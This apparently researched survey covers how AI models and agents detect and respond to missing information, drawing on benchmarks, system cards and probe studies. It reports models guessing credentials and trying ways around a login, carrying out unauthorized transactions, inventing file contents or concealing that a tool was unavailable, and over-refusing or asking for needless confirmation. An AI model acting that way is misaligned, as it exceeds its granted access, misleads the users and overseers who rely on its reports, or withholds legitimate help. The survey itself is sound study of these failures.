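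Models continued to improve in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra not to mention that the tool was unavailable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in about 4,100 simulated sessions on varied subjects, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous Claude models. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, so they don't show how often Mythos 5.1 invents the contents of a missing file.

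Models can respond badly even when the missing information is obvious. Anthropic also gave its models computer tasks that required a login but provided no username or password. All the Claude models tested tried to guess the credentials on every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious ways around the login in about 20% of its attempts. A login screen makes a missing password impossible to overlook, so the fault lay in how the models acted. Anthropic traced the behavior to training tasks that had accidentally rewarded guessing, and it has temporarily withdrawn about half of its computer-use training environments while it fixes such flaws.

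Training can also make a model refuse too often. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes mirages to training that normally gives models no feedback on how to respond when the image is absent or unrelated. The mathematics training had a similar gap, since no problem ever lacked a number. The researchers trained a model partly by contrasting the right image for a question with wrong ones, then tested it with the right image, a blank one, and a real image of the right type that didn't belong to the question. The model stopped answering questions about blank images, but it also began declining some questions about valid ones. Its remaining mirages involved wrong images, such as another patient's X-ray. A wrong X-ray is harder to catch than a missing one because the request looks complete, as does a runner's request that leaves out a heart condition.

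### Medical details that patients leave out

Many tests for missing personal facts use health questions. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians in 60 countries, who wrote the criteria for grading responses. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists "context-seeking" as one of the benchmark's seven themes, which tests whether a model detects that important clinical details are missing and asks for them. For example, if a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child, a physician might award points for asking the child's weight.

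In 2025, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* still described context-seeking as unreliable, although average HealthBench scores had doubled within a year. Scores can rise even when a model asks for context less often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 sought "much less context" than GPT-5.2, yet its score on HealthBench Consensus, a version limited to criteria that several physicians agreed on, rose from 94.5% to 96.6%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 gave more precise answers when the user had provided enough information, but was worse at seeking context when information might be missing.

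Response length also affects the scores, because a long response can satisfy many criteria by covering several possible situations, while a short clarifying question satisfies only a few. OpenAI therefore now deducts points for length, about 3 on HealthBench for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. After this adjustment, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 on the full benchmark and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0. Both scored 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus. OpenAI believes that leading models are approaching the highest scores the benchmark can meaningfully measure, but a model near that ceiling may still ask too few clarifying questions, as GPT-5.4 did.

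Physicians also fail to ask for context. TechBriefly's *OpenAI says free ChatGPT health errors fell 71 percent* (2026) says OpenAI reported that, in 3,500 representative health conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant failed to seek additional context less often than physicians or OpenAI's older models did. However, the physicians responded in writing, and a doctor who routinely questions patients face to face may ask less in a written answer.

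HealthBench gives a model credit for asking a question but doesn't measure whether the user's answer would have changed the advice. A physician who sees only the runner's message might rate a standard marathon plan highly, while one who knew about the heart condition would call the same plan dangerous. A test can expose that difference only if its patient has facts the model can discover by asking.

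*MediQ* (2024) supplies such a patient, played by a program that holds the full record. The model plays the doctor and starts with only part of that record. After each reply, it decides whether to ask another question or give its final answer, so the accuracy of its diagnosis depends on the quality of its questions. GPT-4 and Llama 3, the leading models tested, struggled to gather the information they needed. MediQ was also the source of the AbstentionBench questions on which models almost never abstained, even though they should have declined to answer.

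A model in MediQ may reach a wrong diagnosis because it stops asking too soon, asks about the wrong symptom, or misjudges a complete set of facts. *ALFA* (2025) separates these causes by dividing the doctor's role into three parts, which decide whether to continue, write the next question, and choose the diagnosis. It keeps the first and last parts fixed and swaps in different models to write the questions, so any systematic change in accuracy comes from the questions. The design is sensible, but it doesn't test the decision about when to ask, where a model that never considers the patient's heart would fail first.

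### Requirements that arrive one message at a time

Few people list all their preferences in their first message, partly because some only occur to them later. *UserBench* (2025) imitates this with travel planning. A simulated user gives the model basic details of a trip and says what to arrange, such as a hotel or a flight. The user also has undisclosed preferences that determine which options in a database are suitable. When the model asks about something relevant, the user only hints at a preference, so the model must interpret the reply. For instance, someone who mentions an early meeting near the station may want a hotel close by.

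If the conversation goes several turns without progress, the simulated user volunteers a randomly chosen preference. Real customers do this too, and it keeps the test from stalling. But a model can then learn some preferences without asking, so a good final recommendation doesn't prove that the model noticed what was missing. The number of preferences it uncovered through its own questions is better evidence.

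Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what happens when the user supplies every missing detail, but gradually. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces. The first message gave the general goal, and a simulated user then revealed the rest, at most one detail per turn. For example, a user might ask for a program that sorts a list of customers, then add that it should sort by surname, and later that companies should come last.

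All the leading models tested did much worse than when they received the full instruction at once, by 39% on average. Models often answered early, guessing details the user hadn't given yet, and then relied too heavily on those answers when the details arrived. In the example, a model that has already written a program to sort by first name may patch it repeatedly instead of starting again. Laban and Hayashi attribute some of the decline to lower ability but most of it to lower reliability, meaning that results varied more between attempts at the same task.

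The models could succeed in this experiment without asking questions, either by waiting or by treating their first answer as provisional and rewriting it. The 39% drop therefore measures the harm from committing to guesses too early, and a model that does well on the test might still fail to ask for a detail that the user never volunteers. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

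Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis, arguing that the models are capable enough and that the problem is a gap between what the user intends and what the model takes the user to mean. Their method for closing this gap substantially reduced the drop in several models. This fits the finding that models could do the tasks when they had full instructions. But a model that interprets the user's messages better can still learn only what those messages contain or imply. If the user has never mentioned how to treat companies and no past pattern shows it, the model still has to ask or make an assumption.

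### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both largely let the model judge whether to ask or assume. Under the Model Spec, the model has more reason to ask when an action depends more on assumptions about what the user wants, as in the earlier example of cleaning up a desktop. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

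Anthropic also notes in the constitution that Claude often cannot verify who it is talking to or remember earlier conversations, and may not know why someone wants a task done. A human professional in the same position could phone a colleague or take a day to look into it. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to be unusually cautious about high-stakes actions, but doesn't want it to stop work at every doubt. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask someone a question while continuing with other work, or to make its choices visible and reversible. Anthropic thinks pausing to ask is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

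OpenAI supplements this judgment with explicit rules. For GPT-5.4, it introduced a confirmation policy, which developers can adjust, to tell the model when to get the user's approval while operating a computer. For GPT-6 Astra, the policy covers actions such as making purchases and sending certain messages. OpenAI tested several models in simulated workplaces that included ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of cases without the policy in its instructions and in 7.4% with it. The policy made less difference for the newer Astra, whose rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

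OpenAI also monitors how often its models make the opposite mistake of requesting unnecessary confirmation. It observed this habit in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classifies it as deceptive. Unnecessary requests can be deceptive in that they make a model seem more careful than it is. They also teach users to approve everything without reading.

### Asking first or stating an assumption

A model that states its assumption and proceeds gives the user something useful at once. The laptop buyer, for example, can correct a guessed budget in a few words. Unlike a question, a draft can also help people discover what they want. A traveler may realize that they dislike late flights only after seeing one in the itinerary. For most requests in a chat, nothing happens until the user acts on the response, so the user can correct a wrong assumption with one more message.

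Stating an assumption works only if the user reads it and realizes that it matters. People skim long responses and can easily miss an assumption stated near the end. Laban and Hayashi's results also suggest that a model that has produced a full answer may keep relying on it even after the user corrects the assumption. A brief question at the start can therefore save more time than it takes when a request will lead to a long response.

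A model can rarely make a reasonable assumption about a missing attachment. It can't substitute a typical X-ray for the patient's own, so it should ask for the file and perhaps explain what it will look for. A travel preference usually has a reasonable default, and the traveler will see the proposed hotel before paying for it. For the runner, the model can give general training advice but should ask about heart problems before setting a demanding schedule. Adding "This plan assumes you are in good health" would offer little protection, because a runner who feels fit may agree without thinking about their heart.

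## Signals of missing information inside the model

A model that describes an X-ray nobody sent may have failed to detect that the image was missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. Better detection would help only in the first case. The reply doesn't show which happened, so researchers examine the numbers that a model computes while it processes a request.

### How a probe works

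A language model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, usually thousands long, for every token. These numbers are called activations. Researchers can leave the model unchanged and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect one property from the activations, such as whether a question lacks a needed fact.

To train a probe, researchers label questions as answerable or unanswerable and run each one through the model. They save the activations at one layer and one position, often the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole question but hasn't begun to answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total t into a probability that the question is unanswerable, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). For example, if there were only three activations, 0.5, −1.2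 and 2.0, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −1, the total would be 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 1 = 0.5 and the probability would be about 0.62. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels, and the researchers then test the probe on new questions.

A high probe score shows that a weighted sum of the activations can separate answerable from unanswerable questions. But the two groups may also differ in other ways. If most of the unanswerable questions are about the future, the probe may only be detecting the word "will". Researchers can check for this by training a second classifier on word counts alone and seeing whether it does as well.

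A probe with thousands of weights can also memorize its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) therefore gives words arbitrary labels, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes subtracting the score on such a task from the score on the real one. A simpler check is to shuffle the labels and rerun the test, which should then give an AUROC of about 0.5 if it is sound.

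A probe can pass these checks even if the model doesn't use the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) points out that a model can encode a property it doesn't need for the task. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

It can also be unclear which property a probe has found. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that activations reflect how concentrated the model's possible answers are, rather than a concept such as answerability. The two are often correlated, since a missing fact tends to make the answers more varied. Questions on which a model makes the same wrong guess every time could help show which of the two a probe detects.

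### Questions about passages, and ambiguous questions

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether models detect missing information but answer anyway. They used three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters, all now obsolete, and three sets of questions about passages: SQuAD 2.0; Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google; and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They trained each probe on 800 questions, using the last layer's activations for the first token of the answer.

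The table gives F1 scores for how well one model, Flan-UL2, identified unanswerable questions in its replies, and how well a probe identified them from the model's activations. The hint was an instruction added to the prompt on what to reply if the passage didn't contain the answer.

| Questions | Replies, no hint | Replies, with hint | Probe, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
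| Natural Questions | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 |

The hint hardly changed the probe's scores, so the information was already in the model when it answered without the hint. A probe on the model's input layer, which represents words without their context, scored no higher than 42.2, so individual words don't explain the result. The hint also lowered the three models' F1 on answerable questions by 8.3% on average.

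Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether Flan-UL2 used this information. They altered its activations so that no linear probe could separate answerable from unanswerable SQuAD questions. The F1 of its replies then fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the information had been affecting its behavior, though not enough to make it abstain reliably.

These probes did worse on datasets they hadn't been trained on. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) describes a simpler method that transferred better. It subtracts the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones to get a direction, then scores each new question by how far its activations lie along that direction. On unfamiliar datasets, the share of unanswerable questions this method caught fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for a trained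 probe. But the best threshold for the score varied between datasets, so a developer would need labeled examples from each new kind of task to set it.

Lavi and colleagues then added the direction to the models' activations during processing, a technique called steering. This affected whether the models abstained, but on answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones.

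A model's activations also differ between ambiguous and clear questions. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated the two with 91 to 97% accuracy, and a handful of activations carried most of the signal. However, the clear questions included context such as a time or place, so the probes may have partly detected the extra words.

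Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, controlled the wording more tightly by using minimal pairs, such as a question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year 2006. In Qwen3-4B, a small model, activations at every layer failed to separate the ambiguous versions well from the clear ones. The separation was much clearer between questions about real and invented things, and between harmless and harmful requests.

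Steering Qwen3-4B along the ambiguity direction could still change its answers. When asked "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?", the model originally answered 1940. With the direction added, it asked which bill the user meant. The directions for ambiguity, unknown facts and harmful requests overlapped only slightly, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.19 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), so a single "abstain" signal doesn't explain all three.

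Whether steering works can depend on the prompt. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on images, steering Qwen3-VL-8B toward abstention on intact examples raised its abstention rate from 0% to only 1% with a standard prompt, but from 11% to 54% with a prompt that guided the model. This dependence didn't hold for every model family, but it resembles the effect of Slobodkin and colleagues' hint.

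### Reasoning models that notice and carry on

The written working of reasoning models provides a second kind of evidence. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five such models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 unanswerable problems from the SUM dataset. They instructed the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

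When the models failed, they either invented a missing condition and solved the resulting problem, or kept returning to the same doubt until they reached their 10,000-token limit. The researchers call the second failure cognitive fixation. The weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, correctly abstained on only 17% of the problems in a smaller test set, invented an answer on 28%, and never finished on 55%.

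Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at points such as the word "wait" and asked for a final answer immediately. In more than half of the unfinished cases, the models then correctly replied that they didn't know. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason. This second result is weaker evidence because the researchers had already told the models that something was wrong.

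They also trained probes on activations from throughout the reasoning. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. By then, a model may have written that the problem lacks information, so a late probe may partly be detecting those written doubts. This is still evidence that the model noticed the gap before answering, but anyone could find the same evidence by reading the text.

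The researchers then used the probe to decide when to intervene. At the end of each segment of reasoning, the probe estimated the probability that the problem was unanswerable. If that probability exceeded a threshold, the system inserted an instruction telling the model that information might be missing and that it must stop and reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depended on an unstated value. The system also ended the reasoning early. The table shows the results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable SUM problems.

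| Model | Abstention before | Abstention after | Accuracy on answerable problems before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

The models also more often gave the correct reason for abstaining, which suggests they weren't refusing at random. But much of the improvement came from the inserted instruction. When Liu and colleagues removed it and only stopped the reasoning early, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 26% of the unanswerable problems instead of 61%, and it invented answers more often than with no intervention. They didn't test the same strict instruction at the start of every problem, so the results don't show how much the probe's timing added.

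Models can notice that information is missing long before they finish reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* reports that they identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their written reasoning.

Models still sometimes fail to notice that information is missing, though. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the written reasoning had recognized the gap. After ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with missing premises, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognized it in 77.8% of cases and abstained in 63.6%. The model therefore abstained about 14 percentage points less often than it recognized the gap, and in the other 22% of cases its reasoning never mentioned the gap.

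### Three reasons a question can be unanswerable

A probe would also have to distinguish facts the user left out from facts nobody knows to help an assistant decide whether to ask. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models represent these cases the same way.

The experiments used six open models from four families, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and two datasets for each of three reasons a question can't be answered. Information is missing from the question in SUM and UMWP (a set of school word problems), and from the passage in SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. In SelfAware and KUQ, nobody knows the answer, as with "Did we invent math or discover it?" The probes used the activations for the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they couldn't rely on doubts expressed in its reasoning.

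When Kamiński and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same dataset, its AUROC averaged between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model. With shuffled labels it fell to about 0.5. Word counts could not predict answerability on SUM and MuSiQue, where the answerable and unanswerable versions are nearly identical, so the probes relied on more than vocabulary there.

The probes also worked on a second dataset if its questions were unanswerable for the same reason as those in the first. Probes trained on one mathematics dataset and tested on the other had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 across all six models, and the range for the two passage datasets was 0.77 to 0.90. Between mathematics and passages, performance ranged from good to worse than guessing, depending on the model and the layer. A probe trained on incomplete word problems may therefore fail to detect that a document is incomplete.

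Probes trained on SelfAware were almost perfect on SelfAware but close to guessing on SUM. This gap is weak evidence that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "you did not tell me", because a probe can succeed on SelfAware by recognizing the style of the questions. The answerable questions come from trivia collections, while the unanswerable ones were written separately, and word counts alone reached 0.94. KUQ has the same flaw.

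To control for this, the researchers estimated the part of each activation that word counts predict and subtracted it. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained on SelfAware and tested on SUM, before and after the subtraction.

| Model | Original activations | Word cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 |
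| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 |

In three of the models, the probe now transferred fairly well to mathematics, so the apparent separation had come partly from vocabulary. In the others, transfer remained weak. When the researchers compared the directions, "nobody knows" looked separate in every model at first, but the difference disappeared once they adjusted for how the activations vary together. They leave the question open, and settling it would require answerable and unanswerable questions in the same style. Until then, an assistant can't rely on a probe to decide whether to ask the user or say that nobody knows.

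### Knowing when a conversation has supplied enough

In a conversation, the right response changes as the user adds details. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one detail per message, much as Laban and Hayashi had done. They labeled 1,661 points in these conversations by whether the user had yet said enough for the model to do the task. The tasks were solving school math problems, writing short programs and describing a set of data in sentences. This part of the study used only the four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

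Probes trained on single questions failed on these conversations. At the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, their AUROCs were between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models. In 74 to 98% of conversations, the probes classified the information as sufficient too early, by an average of 1.3 to 2.3 messages. An assistant relying on them would stop asking questions before it had the information it needed.

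Probes trained on conversations had much higher AUROCs, about 0.93, but message position could explain this result. Later messages are more likely to complete a task, and a message's position relative to the length of the conversation alone scored 0.934. When the researchers compared only points at the same message number, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, while a classifier based on word counts in the user's messages scored 0.79. The activations do contain the information, but the experiment provides no evidence that the model had inferred more than simple word counts can predict.

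### Asking when the probe fires

Kamiński and colleagues then tested whether acting on the probe improves results. For single questions, they trained the probe on other kinds of dataset and replaced the model's reply with an abstention whenever the probe's estimate reached 50%. The four models responded correctly to 52 to 61% of the questions with the probe and 32 to 43% without it. But a one-line prompt telling the model to abstain when appropriate raised the share of correct responses to 58 to 66%.

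The probe's main weakness was its fixed threshold. For the two models examined in detail, it flagged at least 94% of the mathematics problems, half of which were answerable, and none of the SQuAD questions. The probe usually ranked questions within a dataset better than chance, but a cutoff chosen on one kind of task was badly wrong for another, as Lavi and colleagues' results would suggest.

For conversations, the researchers used probes trained on other conversations, and had the model ask a clarifying question whenever the probe indicated that information was missing. A simulated user replied with a new detail each time. In one conversation, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each. When the user had mentioned only the 6 trays, the probe's estimate of the chance that information was missing was 99.5%, and Qwen3.5-9B asked how many muffins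 each tray held. It then asked for the price. Once it had the price, the estimate fell to 35%, although the donation was still missing, and the model answered $144. When the user mentioned the donation, the model corrected its answer to $108.

The table shows how often the final result was correct under each approach. With the recap, the user's earlier messages are restated together before the model gives its final answer. With perfect timing, the model asks exactly when something is labeled as missing. With random timing, it asks about as often as with the probe, but at random points.

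| Approach | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Asking at random | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| Asking when the probe fires | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Asking with perfect timing | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Recap | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

The probe was clearly better than random timing. Between 74 and 88% of the questions timed by the probe came when something was missing, compared with 54 to 58% of those timed at random. But the probe was significantly better than no intervention in only two models, and it made Qwen3.5-9B worse. The recap did clearly better than the probe in two models and about as well in the other two.

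Perfectly timed questions raised success by at most 8 percentage points compared with the probe, and not at all for Granite 4.1 8B, so a better detector would have helped little in this test. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining difficulty lies in how models use the clarifications. The Qwen3.5-9B results support this, since the model scored lower with perfectly timed questions than with no intervention. The content of the questions was also a problem, since in 62 to 77% of the conversations with the probe, the model asked at least one question that none of the hidden details could answer.

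However, the test probably understates the value of detection, because the simulated user eventually revealed every detail whether or not the model asked. A model that answered too soon could revise its answer later, as with the muffins, and conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as the rest. If a runner never mentions a heart condition, the model can't use that information to correct its advice.

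The conclusion also may not hold for larger models. A larger model might make better use of each reply, which would make good timing more valuable. It might also ask at the right time after a simple instruction, in which case a probe would add little. Outside researchers can't easily test this on the leading closed models, because a probe needs activations that only the developers can access.

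## Agents given incomplete tasks, 2026

An agent may run dozens of commands before anyone looks at its work. It has time to look for a missing fact, but it can also do a lot of damage by acting on a wrong guess. Gulati and colleagues describe an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it realizes that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking at the second action would have prevented the wasted work, but it would have interrupted someone. Besides interruption and delay, Pu and colleagues count the trust that an agent loses if it asks too much.

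Most real sessions with coding agents open with a brief, incomplete or vague instruction, according to *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated developer works with the agent.

Some gaps appear only after the agent has started. "Return the shirt I bought last week" sounds complete until the agent opens the order history and finds two shirts. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks of this kind in nine simulated apps, created by changing the apps' data as well as the requests. The agent may have to ask what the user meant, report that the request is impossible (for example, because the larger shirt is out of stock), or get approval (for example, because the price has risen). Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 48.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% when it had to get the missing information from a simulated user and 78.1% when the researchers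 supplied it. More than half of its failures therefore came from not obtaining the information.

### Removing details from solvable tasks

LHAW, published in February 2026, takes tasks that agents can already do and removes one or two details from each. The tasks come from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many online tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which involves repairing real programs.

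Pu and colleagues sort the removable details into four types: goals (the result the user wants), constraints (rules or thresholds for the work), inputs (files or data sources), and context. They use "context" only for background knowledge, such as a company's jargon or its formula for overtime pay. Missing context in the usual, wider sense can be any of the four types.

The researchers sort the shortened tasks by how repeated runs on them end:

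- **Outcome-critical:** no run succeeds.
- **Divergent:** at least one run succeeds, but the runs end differently.
- **Benign:** every run reaches the same successful result.

Of 233 shortened office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign. The researchers discarded the other 18 because the runs agreed on an answer that properly completed the shortened request. The final benchmark has 285 tasks from the three sources.

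This sorting is rough because each task was run only three times. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so some tasks in the outcome-critical group must be solvable without the missing detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical programming tasks without asking anyone.

The table shows pass@3 scores for the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks, which are the share of tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts. In the third column of scores, the agent could question a simulated user who knew the missing details.

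| Model | Complete request | Details removed | Details removed, user available | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Three models scored 100% on the complete requests because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those models had solved. The researchers also chose half of the shortened tasks from the outcome-critical group. The drop in scores therefore doesn't measure how often everyday requests leave out something vital.

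Claude Opus 4.5 completed 14% of the outcome-critical tasks when it could not ask questions and 70% when it could. The remaining failures occurred even though the simulated user knew every missing detail. A language model that reviewed the runs judged that failed runs more often involved too few questions, or questions about the wrong aspect of the task.

GPT-5.2 asked questions in nearly every run but finished slightly behind Claude Opus 4.5. It improved by an average of 0.07 percentage points per question, compared with 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.5. The reviewing model flagged excessive questions in 38% of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked any questions, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4.5.

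On the programming tasks, though, asking questions helped GPT-5.2. It asked in 81% of runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and went from 73% to 72%. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levels off or falls as the number of questions grows. That finding is compatible with GPT-5.2's improvement, because the model averaged only 1.2 questions in the programming runs where it asked any.

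Along with the tool for asking questions, these agents received a note that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask for it. GPT-5.2's 97% therefore doesn't show that it would have noticed the gaps without the note. The low rates are more informative, since Gemini 3 Flash did not follow the same note in any programming run.

In the office tasks, Pu and colleagues found that vague wording can mislead an agent more than deletion. The full instruction for one task is to make spreadsheet headers sky blue, and it includes the exact color code. With that detail deleted, the instruction is to change the background color, but it names no color. The vague version says "a specific shade of blue", and the generic version says "an appropriate color". Across the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 29.6% with details deleted, 27.5% with generic wording and 19.2%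 with vague wording.

The vague version of the spreadsheet task contains more information than the version with the detail deleted, but it also lets the agent pick a shade of blue and continue. Deletion may also make the gap easier to notice, but this is still a conjecture because Pu and colleagues tested only one model and didn't report how often it asked for clarification under each wording.

### Patient and busy users

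A good assistant asks fewer questions of a busy person than of a patient one. To test whether an agent would do this, Pu and colleagues added different notes about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. One described a supervisor sitting beside the agent and waiting to answer. Another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The table shows the results for 300 runs with each note. The gain is the average share of checkpoints passed minus 39.3%, the average when the agent couldn't ask questions.

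| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy, not to be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 |

The agent adjusted sensibly, asking an average of 0.99 questions per run when the missing detail was critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the detail was unimportant and the user was busy. But it also dropped some useful questions. Compared with runs that had no description, it asked the waiting user 80 more questions and scored only 2.3 points higher, while it asked the busy user 62 fewer and scored 6.6 points lower.

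Whether the executive benefits depends on how disruptive each interruption is, which Pu and colleagues leave for later work. If each answer takes two minutes, the executive saves about two hours over the 300 runs. But the agent also passes fewer checkpoints, a loss equivalent to about 20 complete runs, so most people would probably rather answer the questions.

### When the answer arrives

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati and colleagues model this with C, the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing fact. If those actions can't be undone, an answer is worth at most 1 − C times what it would have been worth at the start. For example, if 60% of the actions depended on a wrong guess about the output format, at most 40% of the answer's value remains.

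The test used 84 of the shortened tasks from LHAW. The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, a message supplied the missing detail after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions it normally needed for the complete task. A typical message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the models.

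| Missing detail | Complete request | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

The value of learning the goal fell fastest on MCP-Atlas. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and all three models chose JSON, a format for programs. When the correction came halfway through, two of them had to discard three to five actions. The value of learning a missing input fell more slowly. Gulati and colleagues suggest that agents partly compensate for missing inputs by exploring. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables, and what it learns remains useful.

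On the programming tasks, very late answers still helped. An agent that learned the goal 90% of the way through solved 71% of the tasks, compared with 46% for one that never learned it. Code is easy to revise, so the assumption that earlier actions can't be undone is too strict there. These results contradict the claim in the study's abstract that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. Late answers were worse than none in only a few cases, and the samples were small. The results for goals on MCP-Atlas, for example, come from 18 task-model combinations.

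Late answers did waste work. On TheAgentCompany, some of the actions the agent took before getting a late answer were ones it didn't take when given the complete request. The share of such actions rose from 0% for the earliest answers to 21.7% for the latest. Gulati and colleagues treat this share as an upper limit on wasted work, since some of those actions were useful exploration.

In a separate experiment, three models could choose when to ask. Each did 100 runs of TheAgentCompany tasks with the same note that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 runs, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. But the evidence for the best time to learn a goal comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, learning the goal made no clear difference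 at any point, because agents rarely succeeded even with the complete request. The experiment shows that models asked late, but not how much the delay hurt their results.

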